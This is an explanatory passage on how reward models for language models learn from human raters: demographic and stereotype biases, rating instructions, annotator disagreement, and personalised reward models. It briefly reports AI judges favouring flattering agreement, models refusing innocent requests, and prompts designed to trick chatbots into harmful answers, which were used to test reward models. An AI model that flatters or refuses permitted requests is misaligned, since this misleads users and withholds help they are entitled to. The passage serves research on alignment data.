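These experiments follow the effect of raters forwards, from people to models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, started from the other end and asked whose opinions existing reward models already favour. Elle gave seven open reward models 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center and scored every possible answer to each question. The scores r then become shares that add up to 100%:

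share of an answer = e^r(answer) / sum of e^r over all answers

Suppose a reward model gives three answers, ordered from "agree" to "disagree", scores of 1, 0 and −1, which convert to shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a group of survey respondents chose those answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, matching the two distributions requires moving answers an average of 0.28 steps along the scale. The largest possible average move is 2 steps, so the alignment between the model and the group is 1 − 0.28/2, or 0.86.

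Elle compared the reward models with 60 groups of Americans. The models differed considerably in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups, from closest match to most distant, tended to be similar across models. The average rank correlation between two models' orderings was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The orderings were most similar for income groups (0.91), political parties (0.83) and age groups (0.80). They were weakly correlated for ethnic groups (0.30) and almost uncorrelated for citizenship (0.05).

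The models' scores agreed most with the opinions of Southerners and people with less formal education, and people earning under $30,000 also ranked high in agreement. The scores agreed less with some religious groups and with people who held more extreme political views. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not reliably bring the scores closer to that group's opinions.

The method may account for part of this pattern. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, its shares will be nearly equal, and it will resemble any group whose members spread their answers evenly. People with extreme views probably cluster at the ends of the scale, so they would rank low in similarity to such a model regardless of which answers it scored highest. Survey answers also differ from the responses that reward models normally score.

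Even if the order of the groups is real, it can't be traced to the raters. One of the seven models, UltraRM, learned partly from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from an AI model. Reward models can also inherit preferences from their base models, as with the words "Love" and "Freedom". The models in the study are also older, since Elle collected most of the data in 2024.

### Stereotypes and benchmark rank

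*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models for social bias. Most were reward models, and the rest were policies that could be scored in a similar way. In one test, each model scored two continuations of the same text, one that fitted a stereotype and one that went against it. The table shows how often Skywork-8B, a widely used reward model, scored the stereotypical one higher.

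| Kind of stereotype | Stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|
| Gender | 64% |
| Profession | 58% |
| Race | 43% |
| Religion | 40% |
| All pairs | 51% |

The model looks neutral in the overall figure because its preferences cancel out. Other reward models had similar preferences about gender and work. Of 16 models built specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 significantly favoured occupational ones. None significantly favoured the opposite.

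Another test changed only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher 73% of the time, while another leading model scored the female version higher 65% of the time. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no preference, although it had the strongest bias toward gender stereotypes among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to complete the text, Skywork-8B scored the male version higher 61% of the time.

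Across 24 models, those that ranked higher on the original RewardBench tended to make better judgements about safety and morality (a rank correlation of 0.80) and to show less racial (0.56) and religious (0.52) stereotyping. Rank did not predict how strongly a model preferred one gender's pronouns (−0.09), and higher-ranked models seemed, if anything, slightly more inclined to favour gender stereotypes.

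The links with race and religion disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models within the same base-model family, so the family predicted stereotyping better than benchmark rank did. Raters may have objected to racial stereotypes more than to gender stereotypes, but the study collected no rater choices that could show this. Developers who want to know about social bias have to test for it separately, one kind at a time.

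### How little a rater's background predicts

If background strongly shaped people's tastes, knowing a rater's age or ethnicity should help predict their choices. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who had judged texts in five tasks for qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. To predict each person's rating, the researchers trained a language model with the same kind of output layer as a reward model. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary number identifying the rater.

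When the model had been trained on other ratings by the same people, demographic details improved its predictions somewhat, but each person's identifying number improved them much more. Using both was little better than using the number alone. For people who were not in the training data, neither helped much.

Orlikowski and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of demographic details came mainly from raters whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. The combination identified each of these raters, so the model could link it to how that person rated. For common combinations, the details did not consistently help.

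Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, had more success with demographics. Their network has several parts that can specialise, and it selects which parts make the prediction based on the text and the rater's identity and demographics. It did especially well on datasets where raters disagreed a lot. On the largest, with 17,172 people rating toxicity, it beat the alternatives in every demographic group.

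This result conflicts with Orlikowski and colleagues less directly than it seems to. The new network was also given the raters' identities, and on four of the five datasets at least 85% of the raters in the test had appeared in training. One of the weaker alternatives received the same demographic information, so part of the improvement came from the design of the network. Still, the result shows that demographics may be more useful than a standard language model can reveal, and Xu and colleagues found that the value of demographics varied by task. Both studies used ratings of single texts. If raters instead chose the better of two responses, a difference in how strictly two groups rate would disappear.

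### The HUMAINE project

Prolific has studied choices between AI responses directly in its HUMAINE project. Participants pick a subject, send the same messages to two anonymous models, and choose an overall winner. They also compare the models on four qualities, such as communication style and trustworthiness. Prolific staff members Petrova, Gordon and Blindow analysed 119,890 judgements by 23,404 people in Britain and the United States in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026).

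Participants' preferences differed most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

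Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a later report on the project, covers more than 100,000 comparisons up to June 2026, including 50,769 votes with a clear winner. It concludes that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge. This figure concerns matters such as how much people wrote in their comments and whether their chosen response won on every quality or only on some, not which response they chose.

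Prolific also tried to predict the winner from features of the conversation, such as length, flattery and how well each response achieved the user's goal. Accuracy levelled off at about 66%. Giving an AI judge examples of a rater's past reasoning changed accuracy by only about a point. Prolific says the remaining choices may depend on something its methods can't detect, or on raters being inconsistent. It has not shown the same people the same comparisons twice, which it would need to do to tell these explanations apart. The 66% is therefore a limit on the methods Prolific tried, and a reward model trained on the full text might do better.

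Prolific earns money by recruiting participants, including for AI companies, so it benefits if developers believe that human judgements are worth paying for and that it matters whose they are. The finding that demographics play a weak role is awkward for a company that offers demographically balanced samples, but it also helps justify the psychological profiles of raters that Prolific is developing as an alternative.

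The same report found that the rankings of some groups of models differed by three or four places between the United States and Britain. DeepSeek's models, for example, ranked higher in the United States, and Anthropic's Claude Opus models ranked higher in Britain. Prolific's explanation is that demographics are a weak predictor of one person's vote but can still shift an average over thousands of votes. Many models in the middle of the ranking are also nearly tied, so a small shift can move a model several places. The 2.8 places that Petrova and colleagues reported for age may therefore reflect small differences in taste.

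### How a weak effect changes the result

Suppose younger raters choose an informal response over an equally good formal one 55% of the time, and older raters do so 45% of the time. In a team with equal numbers of both, age explains 1% of the variance in these choices. Guessing each rater's choice from their age would be right 55% of the time, barely better than chance.

The table shows what a pooled reward model would learn from teams with different age mixes if everyone completed the same number of comparisons.

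| Younger raters in the team | Informal response wins | Score gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | +0.12 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 47% | −0.12 |

A gap of 0.12 is small, but about 1,100 comparisons are usually enough to tell 53% from 50%, and large datasets contain many more.

As with jargon, even a small difference in score decides every otherwise equal pair. If a developer keeps the higher-scoring response from each pair, it will always be the informal one with the first team's reward model and never with the third's. Changing the team moved the raters' average preference by only six percentage points but reversed the style that every user receives. With the first team's reward model, older users would always get informal responses, although they would choose them only 45% of the time.

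In practice, the two responses would also differ in other ways, and a larger difference in accuracy or clarity would outweigh 0.12 points. Weak group preferences therefore matter most when responses are otherwise close in quality. The penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point also limits their effect. Individual differences unrelated to any group mostly average out in a large team, but a shared preference does not, so it can affect the scores even if it explains very little about any one rater.

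### Whether demographics are the cause

Two groups of raters can make different choices without having different tastes. Kirk and colleagues point out that if men asked about aliens more often than women did, and GPT-4 knew little about aliens, men would give GPT-4 lower ratings even if both groups judged every answer the same way.

Differences in conversation topics can have an effect as large as the group differences in the example above. Suppose everyone prefers model A in 60% of conversations about politics and 40% of conversations about cooking. One group spends 70% of its conversations on politics and the rest on cooking, while the other does the reverse. Model A will win 54% of the time in the first group and 46% in the second, even though both groups have the same tastes.

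HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics, which could explain some of the differences between age groups. PRISM's regional rankings partly address this problem by using equal numbers of each type of conversation, but people could still raise different topics within a type. Kirk and colleagues also found clusters of nearly identical prompts from different people, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked. Ratings still differed from person to person within these clusters. Topic therefore does not explain all the disagreement, although this does not show that religion explains the rest.

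The shared pool that Ali and colleagues used gives better evidence of a difference between groups, since their participants did not choose the topics. Community Alignment could support similar tests, because at least ten people answered each of 2,582 of its prompts. But researchers can't assign people an age or a political party at random, so even in these tests, a difference that appears to come from age or politics may come from something else, such as experience with AI. People who sign up for paid online studies may also differ from others of the same age or party.

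The right response to a difference between rater groups depends on its cause. If the groups have different tastes, changing the mix of raters will change the scores. If they only ask about different subjects, the developer needs to change the mix of prompts, and hiring more people from a neglected group will help only if they ask about the missing subjects.

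## How instructions and the rating task shape the learned signal

The same raters can teach a reward model different things, depending on what the developer asks them to do. Instructions tell raters which features to weigh and which one matters more when two conflict. If raters follow them, their choices become more alike and so easier to predict. The reward model then learns the preferences of the people who wrote the instructions as well as those of the raters.

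### What OpenAI told its raters

Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions that raters used in InstructGPT's final evaluations. The instructions asked for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, does not ramble, and does not assume that "football" means the American game. A truthful response corrects false premises. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, it should say that she didn't, not that the reasons are unclear.

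When these aims conflicted, raters were told to favour truthfulness and harmlessness in most cases. They could still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, raters were advised to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

When raters labelled the reward model's training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers wrote that the reverse order, which they used in the final evaluations, reflected what they really cared about. But following it in training would have meant teaching the policy to refuse some requests, and they had not worked out how to do that without also making it refuse innocent ones.

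Suppose one response is more helpful and the other more truthful, and raters follow the stated order of priorities in 70% of such pairs. A reward model trained under instructions that put helpfulness first would score the helpful response 0.85 points higher. Under instructions that put truthfulness first, the truthful response would get the same lead, even with the same raters and responses. In practice the two aims often agree, because a false answer rarely helps much. On tasks that required using only the supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

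Instructions can also introduce the designer's own tastes. Most people would accept OpenAI's advice against rambling, but the customer-assistant test is more debatable. The test works well for tax advice, but a rater who applied it to poetry might choose a more conventional poem than many readers would like.

### Personal views and shared rules

A developer can ask raters for their own views or ask them to apply a rule. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive and the second prescriptive. Descriptive data show how people's opinions differ, while prescriptive data suit a model that should behave in one specified way, such as one that enforces a social media company's content policy. They argue that developers should choose between the two deliberately, because data collected without that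 choice serve neither purpose well.

To show the difference, the researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
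| The same question with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition made no difference. People who received it disagreed about much the same posts as people who gave their personal views. Asking raters to apply a standard may therefore have little effect unless the developer explains the standard in detail. Raters told only to choose "the more helpful response" probably use their own idea of helpfulness.

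Better agreement would also widen the score gaps in a reward model. If two raters comparing responses agreed 74% of the time, and disagreed equally often about every pair, 85% of raters would choose the more popular response in each pair, and the reward model would learn a gap of 1.7 points. If the guidelines raised agreement to 94%, 97% would choose the more popular response, and the gap would double to 3.4 points even though that response was no better than before.

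High agreement doesn't show that a rule is good, since raters can apply a bad rule just as consistently. Guidelines also can't cover every case, and Röttger and colleagues point out that raters have to use their own judgement in the rest. They cite earlier work in which instructions written to counter racial bias in hate speech labels reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Written guidelines still let outsiders see which belief the data are meant to encode and object to it.

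### Examples that people copy

Instructions usually include examples, and people may copy more from them than the designer intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets that crowdworkers wrote to test language models. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one pattern of wording, and so did about 60% of the items crowdworkers wrote. One set of instructions asked for questions about how long events last. All its examples used the phrase "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions, although there are many other ways to ask about duration.

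For two of the datasets, the researchers also compared questions collected with and without examples. The usual patterns were much less common without examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused at least some of the repetition. Providing more examples did not reliably reduce the repetition. In five datasets, the pattern was even more common in the crowdworkers' writing than in the instructions, and these datasets had relatively many examples.

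These crowdworkers wrote questions and did not compare responses, so the study does not show that examples bias preference ratings. But raters often do some writing too. According to Ouyang and colleagues' figures, contractors wrote about a fifth of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. If instructions lead contractors to write similar prompts, the reward model will learn less about other kinds of request. Examples could plausibly affect preference ratings as well. If every good response in a guide is a numbered list, raters may conclude that they should choose lists.

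### Giving the reward model the criterion

Preference data normally record what a rater chose but not which instruction led to the choice. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes this gap in most labelling projects and proposes that annotators record the guideline they applied to each item. Suppose one rater picks the shorter of two answers because the guide warns against rambling, and another picks the longer one because it is more complete. An ordinary reward model gets two contradictory choices and can only learn a compromise.

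A developer who knows the criterion behind each choice can give it to the reward model along with the prompt and response. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach and divides a preference into two steps. The first is deciding which context applies, such as a criterion or the user's purpose, and the second is judging which response is better in that context. The researchers built datasets in which the better of two responses depends on the context. Existing reward models improved when given the context but did not take full account of it. A reward model trained on the new data judged these pairs more accurately than GPT-4.

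With such a model, a developer could raise or lower the importance of brevity without collecting new choices. Someone still has to decide which criterion applies to each request, and a wrong decision produces a wrong score even if the model scores the chosen criterion perfectly. Arbitrary tastes can also survive within a criterion. If raters judging clarity favour lists, the model will learn to give lists higher clarity scores.

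### Scores, comparisons and time to check

The form of the task determines what a rater can express. For InstructGPT, raters gave each response a score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked the responses. OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings. Rankings remove differences in strictness between raters, because a harsh rater who gives two responses 2 and 3 puts them in the same order as a generous one who gives them 5 and 6. Rankings also discard how strongly a rater preferred one response to another.

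The wording of a question matters too. OpenAI originally asked InstructGPT's raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how people would use the response. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the response contained violent content. Because the raters were not the users, they also had to guess what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong.

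Accuracy gets more weight when raters have the time and means to check facts. The rater in the earlier example always wants the accurate response but can identify it in only 40% of pairs, which gives accuracy a weight of 0.85. With more time or a search engine, the rater might identify it in 80% of pairs, and the weight would rise to 2.20. If the rater were rushed and could identify it in only 10%, the weight would fall to 0.20. The weight on sea imagery, which the rater notices at a glance, would be 1.39 in all three cases. Telling raters to put accuracy first can't make up for giving them no time to check it, and raters who can't check may rely on a confident tone instead.

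There is little direct evidence of how time limits affect preference data. In May 2023, a contract worker for Appen, a company that supplies raters, warned the US Congress in a letter that the pace of the work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous", according to the technology news site Slashdot. This is one worker's opinion, but it describes the conditions under which accuracy would get less weight.

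### Rating work in 2026

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents, obtained by the news site 404 Media, about an OpenAI project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of responses. Writing the summary first makes them consider the user's purpose before they see how the responses handle it, though they still have to guess what that purpose is.

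According to one of the guides, ChatGPT should give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors are also supposed to discourage flattery and responses in which ChatGPT presents itself as human. These instructions are meant to correct a taste that earlier raters and users may have taught the models. But raters still have to decide how much warmth is appropriate, much as people given the short definition of hate speech had to apply their own views.

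A developer also has to make sure that raters do the task. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the work of others. The rules forbid contractors from using AI, and some have been fired for it. Reviewers look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and work finished very quickly. One contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox they either chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

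Random choices mainly weaken the preference a reward model learns. Suppose careful raters choose one response over another 80% of the time, which gives it a lead of 1.39 points. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the response wins 77% of the time and its lead falls to 1.21. If that rater instead chooses the opposite of what the others would, the lead falls to 1.05. In both cases the model still learns the careful raters' preference, because they greatly outnumber the careless or hostile one.

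Raters who let an AI model choose for them could do a different kind of damage, because the model has consistent biases. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, AI judges chose flattering agreement much more often than people did. Suppose raters are evenly split on flattery, but one in ten hands the choice to a model that picks the flattering response 80% of the time. Flattering responses would then win 53% of comparisons, and the reward model would learn to score them 0.12 points higher, even though the human raters did not favour them.

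### What people say they want and what they reward

Instructions usually name broad qualities such as helpfulness or accuracy. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines how such qualities relate to the ratings people give. It uses the PRISM dataset, in which participants said how important various qualities were to them before rating any responses. The analysis covers seven of these qualities, 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses.

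The researchers calculated twelve features from the text of each response. Seven were meant to measure the qualities the survey asked about, and the other five, including length and formatting, were not in the survey. They compared responses to the same prompt and controlled for which language model wrote each response and where it appeared on the screen. The table shows how the rating changed, on a 100-point scale, when a feature increased by one standard deviation.

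| Feature | In the survey? | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |

The language model and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven survey measures of what people said they cared about raised this to 22.6%, while adding the five other features, which nobody had been asked about, raised it to 23.1%. The five features therefore predicted ratings at least as well as the survey measures.

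Participants' priorities also did little to predict which of the seven measures they rewarded. When a participant's relative priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the weight on that quality's text measure was only 0.09 points higher on average, which is not clearly different from zero.

One explanation is that people do not know what they reward. Another is that the text measures were poor. The measure for factuality, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words, which are weak evidence of whether a response is true. Chen and colleagues therefore used other participants' ratings to estimate how factual, creative or safe each language model generally seemed. With this measure, priorities did predict ratings. When a participant's priority for a quality was one standard deviation higher, the weight on that quality was 0.93 points higher. When the researchers matched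 priorities with the wrong qualities, the average effect was close to zero.

People who said they valued factuality tended to reward models that others saw as factual. But how factual a response seems may depend on features such as its length. When participants chose a response longer than the alternatives, they tended to see it as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so a participant trying to reward factual answers could end up rewarding long ones. Lists and headings were also associated with higher helpfulness ratings.

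Asking participants for their reasons did not reveal these influences either. Their stated reasons closely matched how they had rated the response on the quality they cited, but were only weakly related to the response's measured features. A rater who says they chose a response because it was informative may be describing their impression accurately without knowing what produced it.

### Requests about length

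Concrete requests were more informative. Participants could leave open-ended comments after each conversation, and about 7% asked for shorter answers at least once, while 24% asked for longer ones. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in the conversation being studied, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The pattern held when Chen and colleagues used only requests from earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on comments written after the ratings. Participants' relative priorities for the seven broad qualities added no detectable information about the weight they gave length.

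The size of the effect suggests that people who want shorter answers often still reward longer ones. The study estimates that someone who asked for shorter answers in half of their other conversations would give length a weight about 3 points lower, cancelling only a little over half of the average reward for length. This estimate is rough because the method for detecting these requests missed about four in five of them, and about a quarter of those it flagged were mistakes.

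None of this personal information greatly improved predictions of which response a participant would rate higher. A simple model that used the same weights for everyone was right in 65.8% of pairs. Adding participants' comments from other conversations raised accuracy the most, but by only 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the simple model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, added 1.11 points. Participants differed consistently in how much they valued length, but about six conversations each were too few to measure an individual's preference well.

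Rewarding length may be rational here, because PRISM asked models for very short answers and a slightly longer one may often have contained something useful. The study also measured only associations, and its participants rated models from late 2023.

### How much instructions can correct

Chen and colleagues studied survey answers, not rating instructions, so applying their results to instructions requires some inference. Still, the results give reason to doubt that naming the right qualities in the instructions will remove irrelevant tastes. Raters told to choose the more factual response still have to judge which one that is, and if longer responses seem more factual, the instruction could even increase how much length affects their choices.

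Detailed rules about concrete features seem more promising. Raters can easily see whether a response uses headings or repeats itself, and Röttger and colleagues showed that detailed guidelines can make people's judgements far more uniform. But a guide can only address tastes that its writers have noticed, and each rule they add may introduce their own. A rule to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers would reduce the reward for padding, but if raters applied it too strictly, the reward model would learn to prefer a brief answer that left out something the user needed.

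## Combining raters who disagree, and modelling individuals

A pooled reward model gives each response one score, even when raters want opposite things. Suppose 100 raters compare plain answers with ornate ones that are otherwise equally good. Getting a plain answer instead of an ornate one raises welfare by 1 point for 60 raters and lowers it by 5 points for the other 40. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, plain answers win 60% of comparisons, and the reward model scores them 0.41 higher, which is the log odds of 60%. Yet switching from ornate answers to plain ones would change average welfare by (60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4 points.

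The choices don't show how large the loss is. The 40 raters would choose the same way if plain answers were only 0.1 points worse for each of them, and in that case plain answers would be better on average.

Raters who sometimes err reveal more about how strongly they feel. If they choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, those who gain 1 point pick the plain answer 73% of the time, while those who lose 5 pick it less than 1% of the time. Plain answers then win only 44% of comparisons, and the score gap becomes −0.24, in favour of ornate answers. But raters who lose 5 points already reject plain answers more than 99% of the time, so a stronger dislike adds little to the signal. If the 40 raters lost 50 points instead of 5, the win rate would fall by only 0.3 percentage points. A smaller minority can still lose out. With 75 raters who gain 1 point and 25 who lose 5, plain answers win 55%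 of comparisons even with these errors, although they lower average welfare by half a point.

### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instruction they were following, or a passing error of judgement. They proved that a reward model trained on such choices ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule in which voters rank all the candidates and a candidate earns a point each time a voter places a rival below them. The equivalent for a response is the average share of comparisons it would win against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the responses, and a network that can give any response any score, so real reward models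 follow the rule only approximately.

Suppose the raters now also see lightly ornate answers. Sixty of them rank plain answers first, lightly ornate ones second and heavily ornate ones last. The other 40 rank lightly ornate answers first, heavily ornate ones second and plain ones last.

| Answer | Wins against plain | Wins against lightly ornate | Wins against heavily ornate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
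| Plain | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lightly ornate | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Heavily ornate | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The lightly ornate answer is a compromise that no rater ranks last, and it gets the highest score although 60% of raters prefer the plain one. This result depends on the heavily ornate answers being in the data. Without them, the plain answer would win 60% of the remaining comparisons and score highest, even though no rater had changed their mind. The responses that a developer collects can therefore affect which answer a reward model scores highest when raters disagree, as well as whether it can detect the disagreement.

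Raters can also influence the result by misreporting their tastes, a well-known weakness of the Borda count. If the 60 raters who like plain answers pretended to prefer heavily ornate answers to lightly ornate ones, the lightly ornate answer's average would drop from 70% to 40%, and the plain answer would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to score information about the grant lower, which slightly helps most students but leaves those who need the money much worse off.

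Another of their theorems states that any method of turning comparisons into scores will in some cases rank responses differently than their average value to people would, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every response in the same way, but they can disagree when a response matters far more to some people than to others. A developer could ask raters how much a response matters to them and average the answers, but this would give more influence to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers warn could be dangerous.

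### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model could at least report that people disagree about a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the network predicts a spread of scores for each response. In one version it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts the choice between A and B as

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

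where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. If A's mean is 2 points higher and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3, it wins only 74% of the time. The network can therefore learn the spread from single choices. A response that everyone finds mediocre reliably beats bad responses and loses to excellent ones, while one that divides people sometimes loses to the bad ones and sometimes beats the excellent ones.

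The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early comparison data. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model was not given the instruction that applied to each pair. To measure the effect of this hidden context, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response's scores. When they trained the version with a mean and standard deviation on only one kind of pair, this share was 89% for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. When they trained it on both, the share fell to 53%, which revealed the conflict without any labels for the two instructions.

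They then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, using the average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
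| Distributional, both, using the low end of the spread | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows come from a version that predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. It did worse than an ordinary reward model when the researchers used its average score, but better when they used a cautious score, below which the predicted probability was only 1%. A helpful but harmful answer has a wide spread of predicted scores, so its cautious score is low.

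Scoring cautiously, by the low end of the spread, suits safety better than taste. A developer who scored poems this way would favour those that nobody strongly dislikes over a poem that half the readers love and half hate. The spread also doesn't show which readers would love it.

### Disagreement and mistakes

Ordinary reward models are often poor at predicting how evenly people will split. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer, but at only 0.57 for prompts with several.

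To improve this, the researchers had a language model judge each training pair ten times. They required a wider score gap where its verdicts agreed, using a term like the one Meta added for preference strength in Llama 2. The correlation for prompts with several correct answers rose to 0.63. The test was small, and repeated verdicts from one language model may not vary as people's do.

Developers can also mistake a minority taste for a labelling error when they clean their data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million after checks by people, language models and earlier reward models. For one experimental model, they also swapped the chosen and rejected labels on discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data. This raised the model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, and its score on a benchmark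 of real human preferences from 77.3 to 79.8.

The improvement suggests that many of the original labels were wrong, or at least unusual. But such benchmarks mark one response in each pair as better, so they can't show whether swapping labels also erased some people's real preferences. If 40% of raters like ornate answers, a filter that keeps only labels matching the majority turns a 60% preference for plain answers into a unanimous one. Liu and colleagues did record how subjective and controversial each pair was and gave their annotators separate guidelines for such cases, which may have reduced this problem.

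### One set of weights per person

A personalised reward model avoids the compromise by giving the same response different scores for different people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a paper from Google DeepMind, does this with the same weighted sum of features as in the sea-imagery example. The features are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights. If one feature measures how ornate an answer is, it can have a positive weight for one person and a negative weight for another.

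The training data must record which rater made each choice, though an anonymous number is enough. Each choice adjusts the shared features and the weights of the rater who made it. The network learns which features explain the raters' choices, so raters never have to describe their tastes, and the features have no names. To model a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only that person's weights to a few of their choices. This is an ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and reliable to solve.

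The researchers tested the method with simulated raters, each of whom followed a fixed rule. One experiment used 120 raters from groups with opposite preferences about qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The pooled reward model did no better than guessing because the raters' choices cancelled out. The personalised model learned useful features from the same choices, since it could represent opposite tastes by giving those features opposite weights.

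Another experiment used arbitrary tastes: the length of a response, the number of adjectives, the amount of alliteration, and the number of words it repeated from the prompt. The researchers fitted weights to between 10 and 90 of a new user's choices, and the personalised model then predicted that user's other choices with 80% to 90% accuracy. They also had each reward model select the best of 40 responses. One simulated user liked long responses that repeated words from the prompt. When the personalised model was fitted to 30 of this user's choices, its selection suited the user better than the pooled model's 66% of the time, excluding ties.

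Real people would probably have to make more choices than this, because they sometimes contradict themselves and the simulated raters never did. For the hypothetical rater with a weight of 0.5 on sea imagery, 30 comparisons that differ only in imagery give a standard error of 0.38, so the estimate could easily be zero or twice the true weight.

Other methods use what a person has written before. *Personalized RewardBench* added the user's past questions to the prompt, and existing reward models became less accurate. When a separate model first turned those past questions into explicit criteria for the current question, the reward models recovered and often did better than they had without the history. A person's history can therefore contain useful information about their tastes that a reward model can't extract by itself.

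### How much room there is to personalise

Suppose plain answers win 60% of comparisons. This could be because 60% of people always choose them and the rest never do. A pooled model that favours plain answers would then be right 60% of the time, while a perfect personalised model would always be right. It could also be because everyone chooses plain answers 60% of the time, depending on mood or chance. Both models would then be right 60% of the time, so personalising would not improve accuracy. Pooled data look the same in both cases, so a developer can tell them apart only by collecting several choices from each person.

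*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the room for personalisation as the gap between a lower limit, the accuracy of a pooled model, and an upper limit, how consistently people agree with themselves. The paper compares eight methods on three datasets, one of which contains five human raters' choices between summaries of Reddit posts. In that dataset, the majority's choice matched each rater's own choice 81% to 87% of the time, which left little to gain, and most methods performed about equally well.

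The other two datasets used simulated users. In one, the researchers deliberately gave users opposite preferences, and personalised models did far better than the pooled one. In the other, the users were eight existing reward models. One of them agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, but a separate reward model trained only on its choices succeeded. A personalised model that shared information between users was the most accurate on average but only partly captured this user's tastes, so average accuracy can hide a failure to serve the people who have most to gain from personalisation.

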